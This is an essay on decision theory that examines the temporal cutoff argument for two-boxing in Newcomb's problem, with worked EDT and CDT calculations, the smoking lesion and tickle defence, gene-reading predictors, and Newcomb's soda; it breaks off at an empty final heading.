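# The temporal cutoff argument for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem

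## Newcomb's problem and the argument from frozen data

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what a rational agent should choose when the result depends partly on facts she does not know. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever she finds inside. A predictor with a good record of forecasting such choices has already forecast hers. If it forecast one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box. If it forecast two-boxing, it left the box empty. She knows all this except which forecast it made.

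Opinion on Newcomb's problem has never settled. In a 2020 survey, about 31% of philosophers leaned towards taking one box and about 40% towards taking two. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* found that 85% of a public sample took one box under one presentation of the problem, while 66% of another sample took two under a different presentation.

The temporal cutoff argument for two-boxing begins with the fact that the predictor had to stop gathering information before it could predict, while the agent is still thinking. The argument is that her present thinking was therefore not in the predictor's data, so she can take both boxes without her choice being evidence that the opaque box is empty. This conflates two arguments, either of which could succeed if the other failed.

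### The order of events

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out the order of events for a version that somebody could actually run:

1. The predictor examines the agent and collects whatever else it will use, such as her age, her grades or her place of birth.
2. It makes its prediction.
3. It puts the million in the opaque box or leaves the box empty. Nobody can change the contents afterwards.
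4. The agent deliberates, with ample time, and pencil and paper if she wants them.
5. She chooses.

The frozen data are everything the predictor used at step 2, so steps 4 and 5 come too late to alter them. Neal emphasizes the long pause at step 4 because thinking done before the prediction might have influenced it. The agent may start with one view and end with the opposite one.

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
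|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, so decision theorists say that it dominates. But if the predictor is usually right, most people end up in the top left cell or the bottom right one, and the one-boxers among them are far richer than the two-boxers.

### What the two theories recommend

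Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on doing it. Write A1 and A2 for taking one box and taking both, and S1 and S2 for a prediction of one-boxing and a prediction of two-boxing. P(S1 | A1) is then the probability of a one-boxing prediction given that she one-boxes, and the values are

V(A1) = P(S1 | A1) × $1,000,000 + P(S2 | A1) × $0

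V(A2) = P(S1 | A2) × $1,001,000 + P(S2 | A2) × $1,000

Let the accuracy R be the probability that the prediction is right, and assume it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. At R = 0.9, one-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 plus 0.9 × $1,000, or $101,000. So EDT recommends one-boxing.

How good does the predictor have to be? One-boxing has the higher value when

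R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

which simplifies to 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin will do. Many readers of *Scientific American* worked out the same figure after Martin Gardner described the problem in his column there; Gardner, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), printed Nozick's comments on their letters. Nozick himself had presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal doubts this, and anyone who accepts EDT certainly has no reason to wait for a better predictor.

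The threshold also has a more general form. Let p be the probability of the million given that she one-boxes, and q its probability given that she two-boxes. EDT recommends one-boxing whenever p − q is greater than 0.001, the small prize divided by the large one. At R = 0.9 the gap is 0.8, so an argument that EDT recommends two-boxing has to close that gap almost completely. Even a gap of one percentage point is worth $10,000 in expectation to the one-boxer, ten times what she leaves in the transparent box.

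Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose effects have the highest expected value, holding fixed what the act cannot affect. Since the prediction came first, the agent uses her plain probabilities for it, with no condition on the act:

U(A1) = P(S1) × $1,000,000 + P(S2) × $0

U(A2) = P(S1) × $1,001,000 + P(S2) × $1,000

The second is larger than the first by exactly $1,000, whatever P(S1) is. If she is 90% confident that the million is there, she compares $900,000 with $901,000. If she is 10% confident, she compares $100,000 with $101,000. CDT recommends two boxes at any accuracy because R does not appear in these formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the idea to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972. Stalnaker proposed replacing P(S1 | A1) with the probability of the conditional "if she were to take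 one box, the prediction would have been one-boxing". Her act does not cause the prediction, so this probability is P(S1). Howard Sobel later argued that taking two boxes is still the better choice even if the predictor is certain to be right, because the one-boxer who gets her million would have gotten $1,000 more by taking both.

### Two kinds of independence

Causal and evidential decision theorists can agree about how the boxes work but disagree about which relation between act and prediction should guide a choice. Causal independence means that the act has no effect on the prediction. Evidential independence means that learning the act would not change the agent's probability for the prediction, given what she already knows. In the standard problem, the prediction is causally but not evidentially independent of the act.

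Nozick illustrated the difference with a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a dominant gene for a fatal disease, and whoever inherits that gene also inherits a tendency toward scholarship. The other man had neither. The son would somewhat prefer academic life to professional baseball, but becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene, so he considers baseball as the healthier option. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice gives him good reason to revise his estimate of who his father is, but it does not affect who his father is. Nozick warned, though, that resemblance to a clear case is not enough to settle a hard one, because whatever makes the hard case hard may also change the answer.

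Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, represents the same distinction in a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction, because the prediction comes first. Arrows run to both from the traits that the predictor uses and from the decision theory that the agent follows. These shared causes are enough to make the act and the prediction correlated without either influencing the other.

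### Screening off

A common cause, here, is an earlier condition that influences both the prediction and the choice. When two things are correlated only because they share a cause, the correlation disappears for someone who already knows whether the cause was present. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this relation screening off. T screens off X from Y when, for someone who knows T, learning X does not change the probability of Y:

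P(Y | X, T) = P(Y | T)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses the stock example of a barometer. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but someone who already knows that the air pressure has dropped learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer. Intermediate causes can screen off too, just as common causes do. If A causes E only through C, then C screens off A from E.

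Reichenbach had another example, of a touring theatre company, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through it with numbers. The leading man and the leading lady usually eat together. The probability of tainted food on a given night is 0.1, and each of them falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. The leading lady is therefore ill with probability 0.17 overall, and with probability of about 0.43 given that the leading man is ill. If the manager already knows that the food was tainted, the probability that she is ill is 0.8, and learning that he is ill too leaves it at 0.8. But if the two actors shared a second source of illness, his illness would still be evidence about hers even after the manager knew about the food.

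The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. Suppose that half of all agents are of a one-boxing type and half are of a two-boxing type, that the predictor detects the type without error and predicts accordingly, and that nine in ten agents of each type act true to type. The predictor is then right nine times in ten. For an agent who knows nothing about her own type, the expected values are the same as before, $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. If she learns that she is of the one-boxing type, she can infer that the million is there. Its probability is then 1 given either act, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. If she learns that she is of the two-boxing type, one-boxing is worth $0 and two-boxing $1,000, so EDT again recommends taking both.

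So EDT can recommend two boxes, because the agent knows her type. Her type was already a common cause before anyone told her about it, but it screened off nothing for her until she knew it. Neal's conditions for the problem therefore require EDT to use the agent's own probabilities, given everything she knows, including her history, her headache and how far her deliberation has got. For Neal, a genuine Newcomb problem is one in which none of that knowledge makes R the wrong figure for her, whichever act she supposes she will choose.

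### The temporal cutoff argument in steps

The name comes from a critic of the argument in *Newcomb's Paradox*, an internet philosophy forum discussion, but the idea is much older. Some of Gardner's readers wrote that their choice would depend on when the predictor acted. If it acted before they had even considered the problem, they would take both boxes, since their deliberations could no longer affect the prediction. If it acted later, they would try to settle on one box while it could still gather data, and some hoped to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick remarked that these readers underestimated the predictor.

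Spelled out, the argument has these steps:

1. The predictor's data end before the agent's present deliberation begins, and nothing later can change them.
2. The prediction, and with it the content of the opaque box, depends only on those data and perhaps on some chance process of the predictor's own.
3. The agent is free to reach either conclusion in her present deliberation.
4. So her present deliberation lies outside what the predictor tracked.
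5. Her act comes from her present deliberation.
6. So her present deliberation screens off the prediction from her act. Where T is that deliberation, P(S1 | A1, T) = P(S1 | A2, T).
7. So the million is equally likely to be there whichever act she chooses.
8. Whether it is there or not, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. She should take both.

Steps 1 to 3 are part of the description of Newcomb's problem, and a one-boxer can grant them. The argument first goes wrong at step 4. Present deliberation is outside the data in the sense that it happened later, but it may still be related to what was recorded. A car insurer's file stops on the day the insurer sets the premium, so it does not include next year's accidents. The file still helps predict those accidents, and the insurer relies on such predictions to stay in business.

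There is reason to doubt that the cutoff date alone could make the act evidentially independent of the prediction. In every version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor's data are frozen before the agent chooses. If that were enough for evidential independence, EDT and CDT would never disagree about the problem, and half a century of argument would rest on an oversight. That is possible, but the predictor's record of accurate predictions counts against it.

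Everyone in that record also deliberated after the data had ended and felt free to take one box or both, yet the predictor was right about nine in ten of them. If the correlation between prediction and choice fails for a particular agent, the cutoff date alone can't be the reason.

The agent's freedom does not justify step 7 either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory, the philosopher James Joyce holds that a deliberating agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about what she will do to the earlier evidence about it. This principle is plausible, but it concerns P(A1), her probability that she will one-box. Step 7 concerns P(S1 | A1) and P(S1 | A2), the probabilities of the prediction given that she one-boxes and given that she two-boxes. She can ignore P(A1) and still assign very different values to these two.

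### One premise, two arguments

The causal argument needs only steps 1, 2 and 8. The data are frozen, so her act cannot change what is in the box. Whatever it contains, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, so she should take both. The argument does not rely on screening off or on any claim about how her deliberation relates to the data. Its defenders can concede that two-boxing is terrible news. Nozick noted that the proponent of dominance fully expects to leave with only $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes. Gardner's readers who reasoned that their deliberations could not affect a finished prediction were also giving the causal argument, whether or not they believed they had a good chance at the million.

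The evidential argument depends on every step in the list, especially steps 4 to 7. Its conclusion is stronger, namely that p and q are equal, so even an agent who follows EDT should two-box. If the argument succeeds in some case, EDT and CDT agree there, and the case does not meet Neal's conditions for a Newcomb problem.

Refuting the evidential argument does not refute the causal one. If a critic shows that the agent's reasoning today closely follows the patterns in the predictor's file, then her act remains strong evidence about the box, and p and q differ. But p and q do not occur in the CDT formulas, so the $1,000 advantage is unchanged. The critic needs a different objection to the causal argument, for instance that one-boxers fare better, to which causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrational people. Conversely, proving that the box cannot change does not refute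 followers of EDT, because they do not deny it. They can hold that the prediction depends probabilistically on the choice without depending on it causally.

Whether the evidential argument works therefore has to be settled case by case. It depends on what the data contain and on what the agent knows about the predictor's method and about herself. If the data record a trait that has little to do with how she reasons, her reasoning may be independent of that trait, but it may not be independent of a record of the reasoning itself. If she cannot detect a common cause of her choice and the prediction, that cause does not screen off one from the other for her.

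The remaining question is whether the agent is given the screening variable or chooses it. In the example of the two types, someone told the agent her type, which she could not choose and which stayed fixed while she compared her options. Her present deliberation is the middle link between her character and her act, so step 6 is true in a sense, because her act gives no further evidence about the prediction to someone who knows how her deliberation came out. But the agent herself is still deciding how it will come out. Suppose that the prediction matches the conclusion of a person's reasoning nine times in ten, whichever conclusion she reaches, and that people almost always act as they have reasoned. An agent who follows EDT and asks where her reasoning should end still compares about $900,000 for one-boxing with about $101,000 for two-boxing, because the conclusion of her reasoning is now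 evidence about the prediction, as her act was before.

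## The smoking lesion and the two-boxing gene

In the smoking lesion problem, an agent can notice something in herself that screens off her act from the outcome she fears. A lesion causes both lung cancer and a tendency to smoke, by separate routes, so smokers get cancer more often than other people even though smoking does not cause it. Susan, the agent, would enjoy smoking a little and very much wants to avoid cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit the problem to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who published it in 1980. In their version, the agent can neither observe nor control the lesion.

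Smoking does cause cancer in real life, and this gets in the way of the story. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, therefore uses chewing gum and throat abscesses instead, and makes the gum protective. Among people with the bad gene, 89% of gum-chewers die of an abscess, against 99% of the rest. Among people without it the figures are 8% and 11%. Gum-chewers still die more often overall, because most of them have the gene. (Yudkowsky gives overall death rates of 90% for chewers and 10% for the others, which no mixture of these figures can produce, but a reversal of this kind is quite possible. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox.)

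CDT recommends smoking, because Susan cannot affect the lesion. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, because smoking is evidence that she has it. In an example from *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009), smoking has an evidential expected value of −19 and not smoking has one of −2, while CDT recommends smoking whatever probability the agent gives to having the gene. Almost everyone thinks the advice to abstain is wrong, according to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a chapter of Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. If EDT does give that advice, the smoking lesion is a counterexample to it.

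### The urge to smoke

Whether EDT gives it depends on how the lesion leads people to smoke. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that 20% of people have the lesion. An urge to smoke occurs in 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who do not. People with the urge smoke in 80% of cases, and people without it in 10%. Out of 1,000 people, this gives:

| | Smoke | Do not smoke |
|---|---|---|
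| Lesion and urge | 144 | 36 |
| Lesion, no urge | 2 | 18 |
| Urge, no lesion | 64 | 16 |
| Neither | 72 | 648 |
| Total | 282 | 718 |

Of the 282 smokers, 146 have the lesion, so P(lesion | smokes) is about 0.52. Of the 718 non-smokers, 54 have it, so P(lesion | does not smoke) is about 0.08. Among the 260 people with the urge, 144 of the 208 smokers and 36 of the 52 non-smokers have the lesion, which is about 0.69 in both groups. Among people without the urge, the probability of the lesion is about 0.03 whether they smoke or not.

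Suppose that smoking is worth 1 and cancer −100, and that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. If Susan knows nothing about her urges, EDT values smoking at about −51 and abstaining at about −8, so it recommends abstaining. If she notices that she has the urge, the values are about −68 and −69. If she notices that she doesn't, they are about −2 and −3. Either way, smoking is better by 1, the value of its pleasure, so EDT recommends smoking, as CDT does.

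This is the tickle defence of EDT, which Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. A tickle is something the agent can notice in herself, such as an urge, through which a common cause influences her act. Susan's urge raises the probability that she has the lesion from 0.20 to 0.69, but she notices the urge before she decides, and lighting the cigarette does not raise the probability any further.

### What the tickle defence requires

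The defence works if Susan notices the urge, the lesion affects her smoking only through the urge, and she does not choose to have the urge. Small changes to the numbers show how much the defence depends on each condition.

Noticing the urge has to mean more than having a hunch about it. Suppose Susan has only a vague feeling, which occurs in 90% of people with the urge and 10% of people without it. Among people who have the feeling, the probability of the lesion is about 0.67 for those who smoke and 0.30 for those who do not. The gap is smaller than before, but smoking is worth only a hundredth as much as avoiding cancer, so any gap above 0.01 is enough for EDT to recommend abstaining. Whether Susan can have more than a hunch depends on the version of the story. In an online discussion, *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, one participant asks why the agent can't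 check whether she enjoys smoking. Another answers that she can in only some versions, and that people don't seem to agree on which version is the real one.

The defence also fails if the lesion causes smoking in a second way. Suppose it also weakens self-control, so that 90% of people with the urge smoke if they have the lesion and 60% smoke if they do not. Then 162 of the 210 smokers with the urge have the lesion (77%), compared with 18 of the 50 people who resist the urge (36%). Even if Susan knows all about her urge, giving in to it is still evidence that she has the lesion.

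If Susan could choose whether to have the urge, the same problem would arise one step earlier. An agent who follows EDT would ask what having the urge is evidence of. With the original numbers, she would compare a probability of 0.69 with one of 0.03 and try not to have the urge. Her knowledge of the urge settles the matter only because the urge is already present or absent when she starts comparing her options, whereas she has not yet reached her conclusion at that point. Whether she can learn something similar from an early inclination, before she has concluded anything, is a question for models of deliberation.

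### The age of the lesion

Every fraction in the table would be the same whether the lesion formed before Susan was born or a minute before she opened the packet. Suppose she knows nothing about her urges, and she concludes that her smoking can't be evidence about the lesion because the lesion is years old and she is deliberating now. She would be wrong by 44 percentage points, the gap between 0.52 and 0.08.

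The critic in *Newcomb's Paradox* who named the temporal cutoff argument points out that it treats Newcomb's problem like the smoking lesion. In the smoking lesion, the urge is a screening variable because it is the only link between the lesion and the act and because Susan can notice it. To apply the result to Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer has to find a variable there that meets both conditions.

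### A lesion that the agent cannot detect

The obvious objection is that the lesion might act on Susan in a way she cannot notice. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* discusses two versions. In one, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, the lesion affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that Susan's real options are then to try to smoke or not to try. Smoking is evidence of the lesion but trying is not, so EDT recommends trying. This seems right, because a cause that acts after the agent has decided isn't part of what she is deciding about.

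The more serious version of the objection is that Susan may not know her own desires. She could choose the act with the highest expected value given her desires, as decision theory requires, without being able to describe them. Ahmed's answer does not rely on introspection. Suppose Susan knows that smoking is worse news than abstaining and that, if she abstains, it will be for this reason. Then abstaining is evidence only that she is the sort of person who avoids bad news. It is not evidence about the lesion, so smoking is not worse news than abstaining, which contradicts the supposition.

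*Realistic Newcomb Problems* offers a counterexample. The gene causes a desire to smoke so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and have cancer than abstain and be free of it. They all smoke, and given what they want, they are right to. Susan lacks the gene but does not know this, and she cannot tell by introspection how strong her desire is. If she abstains, she can be confident that she does not have the gene, so EDT recommends abstaining. The commentary expresses slight doubt that the case is coherent, but the case avoids the contradiction because Susan does not know how strong her desire is and so does not know that smoking is bad news for her.

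Neal points out that the lesion could also act without changing a person's beliefs or desires, by influencing which decision theory they follow. This is hard to believe of a lesion that makes people smoke, since few people use a decision theory to decide whether to smoke. But if it were true, Susan would not find the lesion's influence by checking whether she had a craving, because the influence would be in the reasoning she was using to check.

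The best reply accepts all this, because the tickle defence was only ever a claim about cases in which the agent can notice the path by which the lesion acts. When she cannot notice it, her act remains evidence about the lesion, and EDT and CDT disagree. Neal similarly holds that an agent who can sense whether she has the tickle is not in a real smoking lesion situation, meaning one that could tell us which theory is correct. It is a further dispute whether EDT's advice is wrong in the cases where the agent cannot notice the path. The usual intuition that Susan should smoke may not carry over to those cases, because most people who have it are probably picturing an ordinary craving.

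### A predictor that reads a gene

*Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adapts the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem. In its version, a study has found that most two-boxers carry a certain gene and that one-boxers do not. The predictor looks only at the agent's DNA. It puts the million in the opaque box if she lacks the gene and leaves the box empty if she has it. The data it uses were fixed at her conception.

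In *Newcomb's Paradox*, the critic who rejects the temporal cutoff argument thinks that two-boxing is right when the predictor relies on a gene. On this view, an agent who learns how the predictor works can set the gene aside by acting on her own assessment of the problem, because the gene is a brute condition separate from her reasoning. If she takes both boxes because she judges it best, her act does not place her among the carriers whom the predictor anticipated. The critic thinks she could not set aside a record of her reasoning in the same way, if the predictor used that instead.

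Whether that is right depends on how the gene leads people to take both boxes, which the word "gene" does not specify. It might give carriers an impulse to grab the $1,000 they see in a transparent box. Say that half of all people carry the gene, and that 90% of carriers and 10% of the others feel the impulse. An agent who feels it should assign a probability of 0.1 to the million being there. If the gene has no other influence on her choice, that probability is the same whichever act she considers, so one-boxing is worth $100,000 and two-boxing $101,000. If she feels no impulse, the figures are $900,000 and $901,000. EDT recommends taking both boxes in either case, for the same reason that it let Susan smoke.

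However, setting the gene aside does not make the agent less likely to have it. Her reasoned decision to take both boxes is not evidence that she has the gene, but her impulse to take them may be. If she felt that impulse, she should expect to go home with $1,000.

The other possibility is that the gene makes the argument for two-boxing seem convincing. Suppose that 90% of carriers are persuaded by the point that the contents of the box are fixed, but only 10% of non-carriers are. An agent who tells herself that she is acting on her own assessment and not on the gene is mistaken, because the gene works through her assessment. For an agent who has not yet reached a conclusion, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, as in the standard problem. She might notice an early attraction to the argument and treat that as a tickle, but this would help only if the gene had no further influence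 on her reasoning.

In the LessWrong discussion, one participant writes that if the gene produces a specific chain of reasoning, and the predictor has worked out that this reasoning leads to two-boxing, the case is no different from the ordinary Newcomb problem. If the gene is only statistically associated with two-boxing, its influence might disappear in someone who reasons the problem through fully. The post's author replies that the gene's workings are supposed to be mysterious. It could, for instance, make its carriers comfortable with causal decision theory.

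### Accuracy among careful reasoners

An agent in this position usually can't inspect the gene, but she may be able to check the predictor's record. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time overall, and its results for players who reasoned carefully before choosing are listed separately. If it is right about only 50% of those players, a careful reasoner's choice is no evidence of what it predicted. The million has a probability of 0.5 whichever act she considers, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 to her and two-boxing $501,000. If the predictor is also right about 90% of the careful reasoners, her choice is evidence of the prediction, and the values are again $900,000 and $101,000. Another participant on LessWrong proposes the same test, saying that a player should take both boxes if everyone tested so far chose on impulse, and should one-box only if the predictor tends to be right whatever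 decision theory people use.

These calculations again assume that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. Without that assumption, a single accuracy figure for careful reasoners can mislead. If 90% of them carry the gene, regardless of what they choose, and almost all of them take both boxes, the predictor will be right about nearly 90% of them. But a careful reasoner who takes one box is just as likely to carry the gene as one who takes both, so their choice is no evidence of whether they carry it. The agent needs to know how often the million was there for careful one-boxers and for careful two-boxers separately.

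The critic in *Newcomb's Paradox* uses overall accuracy as the guide instead. A predictor that is right 65% of the time could get by on crude traits such as greed or impulsiveness, while one that is right 99% of the time must be getting the careful reasoners right too. There is something to this, and a little algebra shows how much. Let f be the share of players who reason carefully, and suppose that the predictor is right about half of them. Even if it is right about everyone else, its overall accuracy is at most

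0.5 × f + 1 × (1 − f) = 1 − f/2

so f can be at most 2 × (1 − R). At R = 0.65, careful reasoners could make up as much as 70% of the players and all escape. At R = 0.9 the limit is 20%, and at R = 0.99 it is 2%. High accuracy makes escape rare without ruling it out. An agent who believes that she belongs to the 2% needs some evidence for it, and her confidence in her own reasoning is poor evidence, since many players whom the predictor got right were probably confident too.

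It is also unclear how finely to divide the record. One LessWrong user asks whether the agent should compare herself with all one-boxers or only with the grudging ones, who would have taken both boxes if they had never heard of EDT. The narrower group resembles her more closely, but it will contain few people, perhaps none.

### Genetic cases and standard Newcomb problems

Some philosophers doubt that a gene can create a real Newcomb problem. William Talbott's *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) distinguishes two kinds of problem. In a standard problem, the predictor genuinely predicts the agent's decision. In a non-standard problem, the predictor guarantees that the prediction will come true by interfering with the decision. Talbott argued that examples with common causes, especially those with genetic influences on choice, are equivalent to non-standard problems, and that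 causal and epistemic decision theories, properly qualified, disagree only about standard ones. If he is right, the smoking lesion cannot decide between those theories.

The comparison with interference fits the impulse gene well, because the predictor succeeds only through the gene's push on the agent, much as if the predictor had done the pushing. It fits less well when the gene works by making an argument seem convincing. The gene still influences the decision, but so do a person's upbringing and education, and a predictor who used those would seem to be genuinely predicting. Almost any predictor who learns something about the agent relies on a common cause, as Sjölander's arrows from shared traits to the act and the prediction show. So a common cause alone cannot make a problem non-standard, or few standard problems would be left.

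Yudkowsky distinguishes the two kinds of problem by asking what an agent would commit to in advance. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines her, even a follower of CDT would want to commit to taking one box, because that would cause the predictor to fill it. She has no such reason to commit in the chewing gum case, because committing can't change her genes. By this test, a predictor that reads DNA belongs with the chewing gum case, because a follower of CDT who hears about it a year ahead still has no reason to commit to one box.

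### Newcomb's soda

Yudkowsky also invented a case that combines the payoffs of Newcomb's problem with the structure of the medical ones. In a double-blind trial, a pseudo-random procedure assigns half the subjects to drink chocolate soda and half to drink vanilla soda. Chocolate soda produces a strong desire for chocolate ice cream, and vanilla soda a strong desire for vanilla. Each subject then chooses chocolate or vanilla ice cream. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda receives $1 million, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose each flavor of ice cream had drunk the soda of the same flavor.

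EDT assigns an expected value of $900,000 to the chocolate ice cream and $101,000 to the vanilla, while CDT recommends vanilla for the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky stipulates that the desire is entirely subconscious, so the subject can infer it only from what she picks, and the first requirement of the tickle defence is not met. He put both problems to four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three of them took one box, and all four chose vanilla, though one said chocolate first. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that some people who take one box are not simply following EDT.

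The LessWrong user pallas replied in *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* that chocolate is the right choice. The argument depends on how much the earlier subjects knew. If they had never heard of any link between the sodas and the ice creams, their choices are weak evidence about someone who has. If they knew everything the present subject knows, and the 90% figure still held, then it applies to her too. Because the present subject is in the same trial, pallas thinks she should assume the others had the same information.

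One commenter objected that this cannot be right, because the soda was assigned at random. If many subjects had been following a decision theory they held before drinking, their choices would have been independent of the soda, and the correlation would not have appeared. In a group of firm believers in EDT, half would get the chocolate soda, whichever ice cream they then chose. Within that group the choice is no evidence about the soda, so by EDT they should eat vanilla. The 90% must come from subjects who were not reasoning this way.

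Pallas answered that the soda might influence which decision theory seems convincing. Subjects who drank chocolate soda would find evidential reasoning attractive, and those who drank vanilla would prefer causal reasoning. The soda would then play the same role as the persuasive gene. Yudkowsky gives this some support in a footnote, where he finds it believable that 90% of the subjects who drank the chocolate soda would choose chocolate ice cream, given how good people are at rationalizing an answer they already prefer. If the desire works through rationalization, then a subject who reasons her way to one of the ice creams is still influenced by it.

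Pallas is less convincing about commitments. Yudkowsky points out that a follower of EDT would rather commit to vanilla before she drinks, because a commitment made then is no evidence about which soda she will get. Pallas replies that if every earlier subject had made a binding commitment and the 90% figure had still held, EDT would recommend committing to chocolate. But if the sodas are assigned fairly at random after the subjects commit, the assignments cannot keep matching the commitments except by luck. The order of events matters here, but not in the way the temporal cutoff argument supposes. A shared cause can influence only what comes after it, so the soda cannot affect a firm decision made before it. A gene is present from conception, so nobody can decide before it.

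The two sides also disagree about whether the tickle defence belongs in medical cases. Pallas says it changes the problem by replacing a gene that causes people to choose gum with one that causes them to feel an urge for gum. A commenter replies that for someone who follows EDT, a hidden cause can work only through her preferences, which she can observe, or by corrupting her use of EDT, in which case it is unclear what "what should EDT do?" means. The first half of this reply assumes the self-knowledge that *Realistic Newcomb Problems* disputes. A later post, *Did EDT get it right all along?*, defends the evidential answer in medical cases generally, while granting that most people on the forum, including Yudkowsky, reject it.

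The commenter proposes a way to turn these cases into proper Newcomb problems. Two genes control how long a person lives. Before she is born, a predictor works out which of two buttons she will press, and edits her DNA to give her the long-life gene if she will press A and the short-life gene if she will press B. The gene does not affect her decisions, so she now has no urge to notice. It is fixed as early as the lesion in Susan's story, but pressing A is still good evidence that she has the long-life gene, so EDT recommends pressing A.

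## A predictor that reads a record of the agent's reasoning

In 2026, Pierre-Normand, the critic who named the temporal cutoff argument in *Newcomb's Paradox*, replied to hypericin, another member of The Philosophy Forum, in a discussion of a predictor that uses a rational profile. The profile is a record of how someone reasons, built from past decisions, writing and test results. The predictor relies on statistical patterns and has no access to the agent's thoughts while she stands in front of the boxes. It is right 99% of the time.

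Hypericin argued that the agent should take both boxes because, however detailed the data are, "that data stops once the prediction is made". In a companion thread, *Can Rational Agency Survive in a Physically Closed World?*, however, Pierre-Normand describes hypericin as a one-boxer who thinks that the character the predictor reads also determines the choice. The case seemed different to hypericin when the predictor had only old records, and hypericin concluded that Newcomb's problem is "critically underspecified" until somebody explains how the predictor works.

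An agent can notice an impulse caused by a gene before she starts to reason, but this predictor has studied the reasoning itself.

### From the profile to the act

Some illustrative numbers show what step 6 of the argument, the screening step, gets right and what it leaves out. Suppose that there are two kinds of profile, equally common, and that the million is in the opaque box exactly when the agent's profile is of the one-boxing kind. Her deliberation reaches the conclusion that matches her profile 90% of the time. She then acts on her conclusion 99% of the time, and otherwise does the opposite by some slip. For 10,000 agents, this gives:

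| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing profile, conclude for one box | 4,455 | 45 |
| One-boxing profile, conclude for both | 5 | 495 |
| Two-boxing profile, conclude for one box | 495 | 5 |
| Two-boxing profile, conclude for both | 45 | 4,455 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The opaque box contained the million for 4,460 of the 5,000 one-boxers and 540 of the 5,000 two-boxers, so P(million | one-box) is about 0.89 and P(million | two-box) is about 0.11. EDT assigns an expected value of $892,000 to one-boxing and $109,000 to two-boxing.

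Among the agents who concluded that they should take one box, 4,950 did take one box, and 4,455 of them (90%) found the million. The other 50 took both boxes by a slip, and 45 of them (also 90%) found it. Among the agents who concluded that they should take both boxes, 10% found the million, whether they took one box or both. So step 6 is true as it stands. Once we know what an agent concluded, her act gives no further evidence about whether the million is there.

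But the conclusion itself is now the evidence. The million has a probability of 0.9 if she concludes for one box and 0.1 if she concludes for both. The link has moved back from the act to the deliberation, and the temporal cutoff argument needs it to have disappeared. Unlike Susan's urge to smoke, the conclusion is something that the agent is still settling. If she follows EDT and asks which conclusion to reach, she compares $900,010 for concluding in favor of one box with $100,990 for concluding in favor of both. (The odd $10 and $990 come from the slips.)

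The 50 agents who concluded for one box and then took both averaged $901,000 each, more than any other group in the table, but they took both by accident. An agent can't join them by persuading herself to take one box, inferring that the million is probably there, and then taking both. That inference is part of her deliberation, which ends in favor of both boxes, so she belongs with the agents for whom the million was there 10% of the time.

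In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) discuss a player who plans to have second thoughts. Their predictor, an oracle named Cassandra, interviews contestants on a game show and is right 99% of the time. They argue that such a plan leaves signs like any other, so Cassandra would be just as accurate even if every contestant adopted it. This is partly a stipulation about Cassandra, but not an arbitrary one, because if second thoughts were common and she could not foresee them, she would be wrong much more than 1% of the time.

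If the agent were certain of her profile, it would screen off her conclusion as well as her act, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes, as it did for the agent who was told her type. Pierre-Normand holds that she cannot set aside an accurate record of her reasoning without reasoning badly. That seems too strong, since the record consists of her own decisions, writing and test results, and she remembers many of them. She probably doesn't know how the predictor classifies them, and a good guess is not enough for EDT to recommend both boxes. If she is 80% confident that she has a one-boxing profile, the million has a probability of 0.97 given that she takes one box and 0.33 given that she takes both. At 99% confidence, the probabilities are still 0.999 and 0.92. She would have to be about 99.99% sure of her profile before EDT recommended taking both boxes.

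### Switching at the last minute

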